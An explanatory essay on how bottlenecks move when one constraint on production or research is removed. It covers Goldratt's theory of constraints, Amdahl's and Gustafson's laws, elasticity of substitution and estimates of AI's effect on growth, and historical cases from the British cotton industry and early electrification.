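# How bottlenecks shift when one constraint on technological progress is removed

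## What does it mean for a bottleneck to move?

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the step or input that, if increased, would raise the output of a whole process. When someone relieves it, output rises until it reaches the next-lowest limit, which becomes the new bottleneck. Managers then say that the bottleneck has moved, though the new limit was there all along. The idea is familiar in factory management. Economists use a version of it to decide what a poor country should fix first, historians have traced it through older industries, and it now comes up throughout the debate about how much faster research would go if AI systems did most of the thinking.

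For example, a small laboratory might be able to produce 40 ideas, run 10 experiments, analyse 15 results and get 12 results through review each week. Every finished result has to pass all four stages, so the laboratory's throughput (its finished output per unit of time) equals the smallest of the four numbers, which is 10 per week.

| Change | Ideas | Experiments | Analysis | Review | Throughput | Bottleneck |
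|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 | Experiments |
| Experiments doubled | 40 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 12 | Review |
| Review then expanded to 30 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 15 | Analysis |
| Ideas multiplied by 100 at the start | 4,000 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 | Experiments |

Doubling the experiments raises output by only a fifth, because the reviewers can handle no more than 12 results. Expanding review then raises output to 15, the most the analysts have time for. The hundredfold increase in ideas leaves output unchanged and raises the number of untested ideas joining the queue each week from 30 to 3,990. A bottleneck can also return. If the laboratory in the third row raises analysis from 15 to 25, output stops at 20 because experiments are the bottleneck again.

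### Goldratt's theory of constraints

The best-known account of this logic comes from the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt. As Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007) recount in *The evolution of a management philosophy*, a neighbour who made chicken coops asked Goldratt for help with scheduling in the late 1970s, and he wrote a program that tripled the plant's output. Commercial software followed, and in 1984 Goldratt and Jeff Cox published *The Goal*, a novel in which a plant manager saves a factory by finding its bottlenecks. What Goldratt later called the theory of constraints holds that a few constraints determine the performance of a whole system. One of his rules for users of the software was that "an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage", meaning that it does not increase the output of the whole system.

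The novel gave examples but no procedure. Goldratt (1996) acknowledges this in *My Saga to Improve Production*, recalling readers who agreed with every page but then protested that their bottlenecks were "constantly moving". The second edition added a procedure of five focusing steps, which apply to the laboratory as follows.

1. Identify the constraint. At the start it is the experiments.
2. Exploit it, which means getting the most out of the capacity already there. Staff keep the equipment running over lunch and discard flawed samples before they use up a run.
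3. Subordinate everything else to it. The people with ideas keep a small reserve waiting in front of the equipment and then stop, and the analysts accept that they will sometimes have nothing to do.
4. Elevate it by adding capacity, for instance a second instrument.
5. Once another stage binds, repeat from the beginning, and do not let inertia become the constraint.

Pretorius explains in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps* that buying equipment comes fourth because it costs money and takes time, while better use of existing capacity usually needs neither. Subordination is the hard part for most managers because it requires them to leave people and machines idle, and many plants judge workers by how busy they are.

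Pretorius finds two readings of the warning about inertia in the literature. Some writers mean complacency, where people are pleased that output has risen and don't look for the next limit. Goldratt meant, more specifically, that people keep following rules they made for the old constraint. Blackstone (2001) illustrates this in *Theory of constraints* with a line of six workstations that can make 10 widgets an hour. Customers buy only 8, so the manager rightly releases material at the pace of sales. Then the firm hires a salesperson and demand rises to 12. The slowest workstation, at 10 an hour, now sets the limit. If the manager keeps releasing material at the pace of sales, enough for 12 widgets enters the line each hour, and unfinished widgets pile up in the plant.

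### Physical, market and policy constraints

Blackstone's line began with a market constraint (demand was below capacity) and ended with a physical one (capacity was below demand). Watson and colleagues add policy constraints, which are formal or informal rules that limit output. The laboratory's limit of 12 reviews a week could be a physical constraint, if there are too few qualified reviewers, or a policy constraint, if a committee meets once a week and by custom hears 12 cases.

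The remedy depends on the kind of constraint. Pretorius goes straight from identifying a policy constraint to replacing it, because there is no point in making the best use of a harmful rule or arranging everything else around it. *The Process Of Change*, on the management website A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, allows one exception for rules imposed by a government, which an organisation may have to live with and should then work within as well as it can. In research, a policy constraint may still serve a purpose, though much of this literature treats such constraints as mistakes that have outlived their reasons. A slow review rule, for example, may be keeping bad results out, and abolishing it would raise the number of finished results but might lower their value.

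Goldratt arrived at the idea of policy constraints after a series of failures. Plants that had adopted the method and outperformed their industries began to deteriorate, and some closed. He thought production had improved so much that the constraint had moved from the factory floor to a mistaken policy elsewhere in the company, where nobody was looking for it. Sales stopped growing, so further improvements in production created surplus staff instead of extra output. At the next downturn, the company cut jobs in the departments that had improved most, because that was where it saw the surplus. Morale fell, service worsened, and customers who had grown used to excellent service left. This is one consultant's recollection, without names or numbers, but each step follows from the one before, and it shows that a constraint can move outside the area that the people in charge of improvement can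 see or control.

### How to tell which limit binds

The obvious sign of a bottleneck is that work piles up in front of it while the people after it run short. In *Bottleneck Walk*, Roser, Lorentzen and Deuse turn this into a method for the factory floor. Full inventories and blocked machines point to a bottleneck further down the line, while empty inventories and idle machines point to one further up.

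However, queue length is a poor guide to the bottleneck when every stage works at full capacity. In the laboratory that has doubled its experiments, twenty surplus ideas a week collect in front of the equipment, five surplus results in front of the analysts, and three in front of the reviewers. The reviewers are the bottleneck even though their queue is the shortest, because in a simple line like this one the bottleneck is the last stage with a growing queue. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002) add in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection* that some stages have no room for a queue, and that in an overloaded plant every store in front of the bottleneck fills up, so queue lengths no longer help to locate it.

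Shadow prices also help locate the bottleneck. The shadow price of an input is the gain in output or profit from one more unit of it. In the original laboratory, one more experiment a week brings one more finished result, while one more idea, analysis or review brings none. After the doubling, the shadow price of an experiment falls to zero and that of a review rises from zero to one result.

Blackstone gives an example in which the shadow price is an amount of money. An imaginary firm makes three products on five machines, and only machine D lacks the time to meet all orders. It has 2,400 minutes a week and would need 3,625. Ordinary cost accounting ranks the products by profit per unit, which is $30 for Y, $25 for Z and $10 for X. The firm therefore makes all 75 Ys that customers want, uses D's remaining time on 52 Zs, and makes no Xs. On Blackstone's figures for prices, materials and running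 costs, this plan loses $410 a week. Ranking the products by what they earn per minute on D, after materials, puts Z first at $4.50, X second at $3.33 and Y last at $2.80. If the firm makes every Z and X that customers want and fills the remaining time with 26 Ys, it earns a profit of $820 a week. The shadow price of a minute on D is then $2.80, while a minute on any other machine has a shadow price of zero.

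Market prices sometimes also show which constraint is binding. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, note that firms bid up the pay of workers whose skills are scarce. Unemployment among educated young people suggests that something other than education is holding the economy back. Their framework builds on growth diagnostics. Dani Rodrik's *Diagnostics Before Prescription* describes this approach as a search for a country's most serious constraint, because constraints do not all bind equally.

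The most direct way to test whether something is a bottleneck is to add more of it and see whether total output rises. If output does not rise, the limit lies elsewhere. The growth of schooling in developing countries has been a very large, unplanned test of this kind. Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand. By 2005 Thais had only as many years of schooling as Ghanaians had reached in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. Schooling was evidently not enough to raise Ghana's income. It is harder to say whether skills were the constraint, because years in school are a poor measure of skill. In six of ten developing countries in a study they cite, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. When years of schooling rise but skills stay as scarce as before, the test can wrongly rule out skills as the bottleneck.

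By these tests, the bottleneck need not be the slowest, most expensive or least efficient step, though people often assume it is. Suppose each analysis in the laboratory takes three weeks but the analysts keep 45 going at once. They still complete 15 a week. Halving the time would deliver each result sooner but leave the laboratory's output at 10 a week. Similarly, if experiments are expensive and reviewers volunteer, experiments will dominate the budget even after review has become the bottleneck. Cheaper experiments will then save money but leave output at 12 a week unless the laboratory spends the savings on reviewers. In an exercise in the TOC Institute's *Theory of Constraints (TOC) of Dr. Eliyahu Goldratt*, trainees see an efficiency report, and most choose to work on the least efficient process. A list of capacities then shows that the constraint is a different process.

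### Where research differs from a factory

In the laboratory example, each idea goes through every stage once, in order. In real research, some stages are repeated, for example when a reviewer asks for another experiment or the analysis shows that the question was badly put. Suppose reviewers send a third of results back to the experiment stage, with the same odds each time. A finished result then takes one and a half experiments on average, and the original laboratory completes fewer than seven a week instead of 10. If the people with ideas, who have time to spare, design each experiment more carefully so that only a sixth of results come back, output rises to just over eight a week with no new equipment. Their work at a non-bottleneck raises output because it reduces the load on the bottleneck, which is compatible with Goldratt's second step but not with the slogan about mirages.

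Research results also differ in quality, unlike the identical units a factory counts, and one result may be worth more than a thousand others. If the laboratory tests ideas in the order they arrive, the hundredfold increase in ideas only creates a queue. If someone can pick out the 10 best of 4,000, the laboratory still finishes 10 results a week, but they may be much better ones. The improvement depends on how well people can judge ideas before testing them, so sorting becomes a fifth stage with its own capacity. Projects in general pose a related difficulty, according to Watson and colleagues, because most are one-off undertakings with unique outputs, which gives managers less chance to adjust safety margins from experience than they would have on a production line.

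Several limits can also bind at once. Trietsch (2004), a critic of Goldratt, argues in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)* that concentrating on a single bottleneck is correct only when capacities are fixed and jobs never compete for the same resource, conditions that never hold in practice. Trietsch adds that the fourth step undermines the rest of the method, because each time a firm elevates its tightest constraint, capacities draw closer together and more of them limit output at the same time. The laboratory soon reaches this point. With capacity for 20 experiments, 20 analyses and 30 reviews, adding one experiment or one analysis alone produces no extra result, but adding both produces one. Anyone who tested the stages one at a time would conclude that neither was a bottleneck. Researchers can also sometimes substitute one input for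 another, such as a careful simulation for an experiment. How much this eases a limit depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution.

Even in a simple production line, random variation can move the bottleneck between machines when one is only about a tenth slower than the rest. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka simulated four machines in a row, three needing an average of one second per part and one needing 1.1 seconds, with random variation throughout. They defined the bottleneck at any moment as the machine that had been working longest without a break. The slow machine was the sole bottleneck for only 33 percent of the time, and for another 29 percent the bottleneck was shifting to or from it. When parts instead moved between the machines in random order, which is closer to how research proceeds, the slow machine was the sole bottleneck for 34 percent of the time. Parts arrived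 slightly more slowly than even the slow machine could process them, so these percentages show which machine was holding up the others at each moment but are little guide to what limited output in the long run.

Readers can identify the next bottleneck in the table at the beginning because all four capacities are known. Researchers rarely know the capacities of their own processes. If a review process has never received more than 10 results a week, nobody can tell that it will jam at 12 until the experiments speed up. Factories have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Bottleneck Prediction Using the Active Period Method in Combination with Buffer Inventories* notes that many detection methods find only past and present bottlenecks, and proposes forecasting the next one from the stock and free space around each machine. This requires a process that someone can watch closely and that changes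 little from week to week. Goldratt had neither advantage when the constraint moved off the factory floor, and he later wrote that he should have predicted the move but did not until the first few plants were in trouble.

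## How much is gained when one limit is removed?

In the laboratory example, the stages ran side by side, and speeding up any stage except the slowest gained nothing. In a single project, however, the steps usually follow one another and each adds to the total time, so speeding up any step shortens the project. The time saved depends on the share of the total that step used to take.

### Amdahl's law

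Suppose a project takes one year. Thinking takes a fraction p of it, and everything else (building equipment, running experiments, waiting for approval) takes the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes only p/s of a year, while the rest takes as long as before. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 40 percent of the project, making it ten times faster cuts the year to 0.64 years, so the project runs 1.56 times as fast. Making it instant raises this only to 1.67. If thinking takes 90 percent, the project runs 5.3 times as fast with the tenfold speedup and 10 times as fast with instant thinking. Going from ten times faster to instant helps the second project much more because thinking still takes almost half of its time after the tenfold speedup, compared with 6 percent in the first project.

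The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. Many engineers at the time wanted to build faster computers by linking processors to work in parallel. Amdahl objected that about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping, such as managing data, which apparently had to run in sequence. If 40 percent had to run in sequence, a program could never run more than 2.5 times as fast. Amdahl thought that designers might halve the housekeeping but were unlikely to cut it to a third, and he put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that they would waste their effort on parallel machines unless sequential processing improved nearly as much.

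In research, p is easy to overestimate because it is thinking's share of elapsed time, which can be much smaller than its share of working hours. If scientists think for 40 percent of the year but do half of that thinking while experiments are running anyway, making thinking instant saves only a fifth of the year, and the project runs 1.25 times as fast.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law holds the rest of the project fixed, but extra thinking can sometimes replace an experiment. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

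The standard formula for working with σ is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. According to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961. For two equally weighted inputs A and B, output Y is

Y = (½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches the square root of AB as σ approaches 1. In the table, A and B both start at one unit and produce one unit of output. A then increases while B stays the same.

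| σ | Output with 10 times as much A | With 100 times as much A | With unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The top row is the laboratory again, where only the scarcest input counts. In the rows below it, the result depends mainly on whether σ is below or above 1, which determines the sign of the exponent (σ−1)/σ. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so A's term shrinks towards zero as A grows, and the amount of B sets a ceiling on output. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so A's term grows without limit, and the process could run without any B. When σ is exactly 1, the process still needs some B, but output has no ceiling. Growiec and Muck accordingly treat the difference between σ below 1 (complements) and σ above 1 (substitutes) as crucial for long-run growth.

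At σ = 0.5 the CES formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. If thinking has weight p and becomes s times as abundant, output is multiplied by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). The situations differ, however, because a team whose project follows Amdahl's law can use the time it saves to start the next project sooner, whereas the CES calculation holds the scarce input fixed.

### The ceiling on the gain

The most that an unlimited input can add depends on σ and on the input's share of total costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general rule. In a competitive market, each input's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets of the CES formula. Let p now be the cost share of the input that becomes unlimited. When σ is below 1 its term vanishes, a fraction 1 − p of the sum remains, and the outer exponent turns this into the ceiling:

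largest possible gain = (1 − p)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − p), the same as Amdahl's limit for instant thinking.

The economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one. In a talk with the same title, Jones asks how much richer Americans would be with infinite software today. Software makes up about 2 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, they would be 1/0.98 times as rich, or about 2 percent richer.

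Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to a bolder case, in which machines do all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP would rise by just under a fifth. At 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
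|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for small shares, because the gain is tiny in every column. For large shares, two people who agree about what machines will be able to do can still get estimates of the gain that differ by a factor of a thousand if they choose different values of σ.

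The 2 percent figure is also based on the assumption that infinite software would do only what software does now. If it also took over the work of accountants or laboratory technicians, the share in the formula would include their pay, and the ceiling would be higher.

### Why spending moves to the scarce input

An input becomes cheaper as it becomes more abundant, and when σ is below 1 its price falls faster than its use grows. In the example with two equally weighted inputs, A and B each start with half of the costs. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in A cuts A's share to 9 percent and raises B's to 91 percent. At σ = 1 the shares do not change, and at σ = 2 A's share rises to 76 percent. De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, call this link between σ and the income share of the faster-growing input the standard proposition.

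The same shift happens between whole sectors, where economists call it the Baumol effect or Baumol's cost disease. In William Baumol's usual example, a string quartet needs as long to play a piece by Beethoven as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen sharply, so concerts become relatively expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that Baumol observed in 1967 that fast-improving sectors such as agriculture often shrink as a share of GDP, while slow-improving ones grow. They infer that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

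Computers are a good test of whether inputs are complements. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. People were also finding new uses for computers, which should have pushed the share up, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that computing and the other inputs are complements. It does not give a precise value for σ, and the rise in the 1990s shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for several years.

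### Why the last weak links are worth the most

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) is the best-known account of processes in which one bad step spoils the rest. It is named after the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made the O-rings malfunction. In Kremer's model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives that task on average. These qualities multiply, so a product that needs ten tasks, each with a quality of 0.8, keeps only 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 percent, of its full value.

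In this model, quantity cannot make up for quality. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Improving one task also adds more value when the others are done well. If one of ten tasks is at 0.8, perfecting it adds less than 3 percentage points to the product's value when the other nine are also at 0.8, but 20 points when they are already perfect. Firms with excellent workers in every other job therefore offer the most for an excellent worker in the last one.

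In Kremer's model, perfecting a task always raises output by the same 25 percent. When σ is below 1, even the proportional gain grows as fewer weak links remain. Suppose output depends on 20 equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines make one task after another infinitely productive.

| Tasks made infinitely productive, out of 20 | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 |
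| 17 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 10 |
| 19 | 20 |
| 20 | No ceiling |

The first ten tasks together double output, and so does the nineteenth on its own. At σ = 0.3, the first 17 tasks together only slightly more than double output. Slow growth during most of the process is therefore weak evidence about growth at the end. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, output explodes only after machines take over the last tasks that need people.

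### Solving larger problems

Amdahl's law calculates how much sooner a fixed amount of work is finished, but people with faster tools often take on more work instead. John Gustafson made this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), after tests at Sandia National Laboratories on a computer with 1,024 processors. The tests achieved speedups of 1,021 on a simulation of beam stress, 1,020 on surface waves and 1,016 on unstable fluid flow. The sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time on a single processor, and for those shares Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

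The Sandia team had enlarged the problems along with the machine. Users who get more processors typically choose a finer grid or simulate more time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows, while the time for loading the program and similar sequential steps stays roughly constant. Gustafson therefore holds the running time fixed. If a fraction p′ of that time goes to parallel work on N processors, one processor would need (1 − p′) + p′N times as long for the same job. This ratio is called the scaled speedup, and the formula is now known as Gustafson's law.

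Under this rule, a team that still spends 40 percent of its one-year project thinking, but thinks ten times as fast, does work that would once have taken 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. That is a speedup of 4.6, compared with 1.56 under Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* compares the two formulas for the same percentages and attributes the gap to different definitions of the sequential share. At the old speed, thinking would have taken 4 of the larger project's 4.6 years, or 87 percent. With p at 87 percent, Amdahl's law also gives 4.6. The dispute is therefore about which project people will choose to do, not about the arithmetic.

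The gain also depends on whether the extra work is worth as much as the old. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) warns that doing more work doesn't mean solving a proportionally larger problem, because in many scientific calculations the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times as much computing handles a problem only ten times as large. Similarly, the team with 4.6 years' worth of work has done ten times as much thinking but run the same number of experiments. The extra thinking may lead to much better experiments, as when the laboratory could pick the 10 best of 4,000 ideas, but there is no reason to expect the results to be worth 4.6 times as much.

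### Redesigning the process

People can also change the process so that it needs less of the scarce input. Coey (2025) argues that production functions are not fixed, and that large productivity gains in one sector create strong incentives to find substitutes for what slower sectors produce. Recordings, for example, let millions of people hear a string quartet without hiring one, even though a quartet still takes as long to play a piece. But Coey grants that code can hardly substitute for houses, and the blog Conversable Economist (2026) lists land and natural resources among the things AI will not create.

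Redesign takes time, so σ is higher in the long run than in the short run. A laboratory that gets cheap simulation may at first run the same experiments with better planning. Over several years it can validate its simulations, drop the experiments they make unnecessary and train its staff differently. In the two-input example, if σ is 0.3 at first, a tenfold increase in the abundant input multiplies output by only about 1.3. If redesign raises σ to 0.7, the same increase multiplies output by about 2.4.

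Jones and Tonetti's model includes a form of redesign, because firms hand tasks to machines when that becomes cheaper. This makes the elasticity between capital and labour higher than the elasticity between tasks. Their estimates suggest that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks were automated in each decade, and using a σ of 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the result to 57 percent.

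Even so, redesign does not seem to have pushed σ above 1 for the economy as a whole. The estimates for capital and labour that Jones and Tonetti review range from 0.3 to 0.7, even though they already reflect some of this adjustment. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that such history is a good guide to AI. Coey argues that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks by a fixed rule, whereas inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Machines may also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Both points are plausible, but high rewards do not guarantee that a substitute exists. Amdahl acknowledged that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another, but argued that the remaining bottlenecks were still there because they were not easy to remove.

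## Did older industries follow this sequence?

The British cotton industry is the usual historical example of a moving bottleneck. To make cotton cloth, people had to clean the raw fibre, card it (comb it into loose rolls), spin it into yarn, weave the yarn and bleach the cloth. Between 1733 and the 1820s, inventors mechanised or sped up every step. In the traditional account, each invention created the shortage that the next one solved. The main dates are fairly certain, but historians disagree about whether one invention led to the next.

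### Cotton, step by step

In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the crosswise thread through the loom by pulling a cord instead of passing it by hand. The traditional story begins with the shuttle increasing demand for yarn. Hahn's *A Myth of Machines* traces one version of this story to William Radcliffe, who wrote in 1828 that each weaver came to need as much yarn as five to eight people could spin. Edward Baines (1835) called the shortage of yarn the great impediment to the industry's progress. Spinners in thousands of cottages worked from morning till night, but their wheels made only one thread at a time.

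Three machines ended the shortage. The first was James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which the historian Styles dates to 1764–6. The first version had eight spindles, so one person could spin eight threads at once, but the yarn was strong enough only for the crosswise threads. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew the cotton out between rollers and made the stronger yarn needed for the lengthwise threads. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of both and could spin very fine yarn. O'Brien writes in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global History* that the jenny raised output per worker seven- or eightfold, and that water-powered rollers raised it much more. Harold Catling estimated in *The Spinning Mule* (1970) that Indian hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. The first mules cut this to about 2,000 hours, and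 power-assisted mules cut it to about 300 by the mid-1790s.

Weaving was the next limit. According to a family memoir that O'Brien quotes, the clergyman Edmund Cartwright heard some gentlemen worry over dinner that Britain would soon spin more yarn than its weavers could use. They feared that foreigners would buy the surplus and undercut British cloth. Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Richard Roberts did not make a commercially successful one until 1822.

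In the meantime, manufacturers recruited more weavers, and for decades this gave them the extra capacity they needed. Hahn reports that the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain tripled between 1795 and 1833, and that in 1829 they still outnumbered power-loom workers by four to one. According to David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), British use of raw cotton had already risen from about 2.5 million pounds in 1760 to 22 million in 1787, before power looms contributed anything.

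The supply of raw cotton also had to grow. The variety that grew best across the American South had sticky seeds, and one person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds and could clean about 50 pounds a day. American cotton exports rose from roughly half a million pounds in 1793 to about 18 million in 1800. Planters then needed more land and more people to grow and pick the crop, and they expanded slavery to get the labour. Workers picked cotton by hand until mechanical pickers came into use in the 1940s, about 150 years after the gin.

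The limit on bleaching was time. Bleachers treated cloth with alkali and sour milk and laid it out in fields for weeks or months. In 1785 the French chemist Claude Berthollet showed that chlorine could whiten cloth. In 1799 Charles Tennant patented a bleaching powder that was easy to transport, and bleaching then took days.

| Step | Early version | Version in practical use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
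| Hand weaving | Flying shuttle, 1733 | Lancashire cotton weaving, around 1750 | About 17 years |
| Spinning with rollers | Lewis Paul's machine, 1738 | Water frame, 1769 | 31 years |
| Spinning with many spindles | Jenny, 1764–6 | Workshops, by 1769 | 3 to 5 years |
| Power weaving | Cartwright's loom, 1785 | Roberts's loom, 1822 | 37 years |
| Bleaching | Berthollet's chlorine, 1785 | Tennant's powder, 1799 | 14 years |
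| Cleaning raw cotton | Gin, 1793 | Large exports, by 1800 | Under 7 years |

These dates overlap too much to form a sequence. Roller spinning was already under development in the 1730s, and the cotton gin and bleaching powder arrived while weaving was supposedly the bottleneck. It is also unclear whether a shortage of raw cotton ever held the industry back for long before the gin. O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, in *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, note that from the 1760s the supply of cotton responded to demand more readily than the supply of wool, flax, hemp or silk.

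### Why a limit attracts inventors

A firm profits from any reduction in costs, so the profit motive doesn't explain why inventors work on one problem rather than another. Rosenberg (1969) argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that certain events act as focusing devices, which direct attention to a particular problem. The most common is an imbalance between parts that have to work together. In the 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a fast new tool, but their drills worked more slowly on the inside. They couldn't fully benefit from the new tool until they adopted a drill with a channel for oil, which cooled the cutting edge and washed away the chips.

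A larger imbalance followed the invention of high-speed steel, which Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited in Paris in 1900. Tools made from it could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 before. Existing machines could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned the machines' frames, drives and controls. They also replaced crude pulleys with gears that let an operator change speed by moving a lever. This improvement went beyond what the new steel required. Rosenberg inferred that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

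Strikes and interrupted supplies can focus attention in the same way. Roberts invented a self-acting mule in 1825 after Manchester manufacturers asked for help during a strike by their spinners. When the American Civil War cut off cotton to Britain, textile firms found ways to waste less of it, but they also made improvements that saved labour and capital. In both cases the limit was the sudden loss of an input. Employers also wanted protection against losing it again, so the savings in an ordinary year understate what the new machines were worth to them.

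The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. He used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that lags behind the others. Such parts can include companies and laws as well as machines. Rough Type's *Reverse salients* explains that the phrase comes from military jargon for a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind the front. Hughes also found that inventors working independently concentrated on the same obstacles in generators, transformers, lamps and motors, as *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts.

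### Direct current and the distance limit

Hughes's best-known case is the short range of Thomas Edison's first power stations, which opened in 1882 and supplied direct current at low voltage. The technology writer Tom Standage, quoted in *Reverse Salients*, puts their efficient range at a couple of kilometres. A station could therefore serve a dense city centre but not a scattered town or a distant factory.

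Some power turns into heat in the wires, and this loss grows with the square of the current. Delivering the same power at ten times the voltage requires a tenth of the current, so the loss in the same wire falls to a hundredth. Edison could not simply raise the voltage, because his customers' lamps needed a low one and there was no cheap way to step direct current down. Thicker wires would also have reduced the loss, but copper was expensive. Edison's engineers first improved the layout of the wires, which cut the cost of copper by 87 percent, and then introduced a three-wire system that cut the remaining copper by 62 percent. Together these changes reduced the copper needed to about a twentieth of the original amount, but the system still could not economically supply customers much more than a mile away.

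Alternating current removed the distance limit because a transformer can easily raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use. George Westinghouse introduced a commercial system in 1886. Hughes concluded that when engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within an existing system, the solution may be a new, competing system. The new system lacked a good motor until Nikola Tesla and others developed one in the following years.

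Engineers have since returned to direct current for many long-distance lines, where at high voltage it needs fewer conductors and loses less power than alternating current. The original obstacle was therefore the difficulty of changing direct current's voltage, which electronic converters eventually overcame.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to raise productivity

Cheap transmission made electricity available to factories, but most of them gained little from it at first. Paul David studied this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists wondered why computers had not raised measured productivity. In 1899, 17 years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and David found no clear effect on manufacturing productivity before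 the 1920s.

In a steam factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors of a heavy building. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and repairing one shaft could stop a whole section of the factory.

Early adopters of electric power usually replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts in place, or used several motors to drive separate groups of machines. This saved some energy, but the larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, move materials with overhead cranes and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

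A firm had to redesign its factory to get those gains, and few owners wanted to scrap a building that still worked. David therefore expected the new layouts to appear first in industries that were growing and building new plants anyway. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn to design for it. The motor had stopped being the main constraint long before productivity rose. This is the clearest historical case of a constraint moving from a device to the organisation around it. It resembles the inertia that Goldratt warned about, except that the old constraint survived in the buildings as well as in people's habits.

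David found that productivity accelerated more in industries where electric motor capacity grew faster, a relationship that could account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. But the firms that installed motors fastest may also have been better managed or have introduced assembly lines at the same time. The study gives stronger evidence for why the delay was long than for how much of the eventual gain came from electricity.

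### Did the flying shuttle cause the spinning machines?

O'Brien rejects the traditional link between Kay's shuttle and the machines that followed it. The shuttle raised weavers' output by about 30 percent for wide cloth and only 10 to 17 percent for narrow cloth, far less than the doubling in the traditional account. Most Lancashire cottons were narrow, and few cotton weavers used the shuttle before the middle of the eighteenth century. If Radcliffe's figure of five to eight spinners per weaver applies to weavers using the shuttle, and the shuttle had raised their output by 17 percent, each weaver had needed 4.3 to 6.8 spinners before it, so most of the imbalance already existed.

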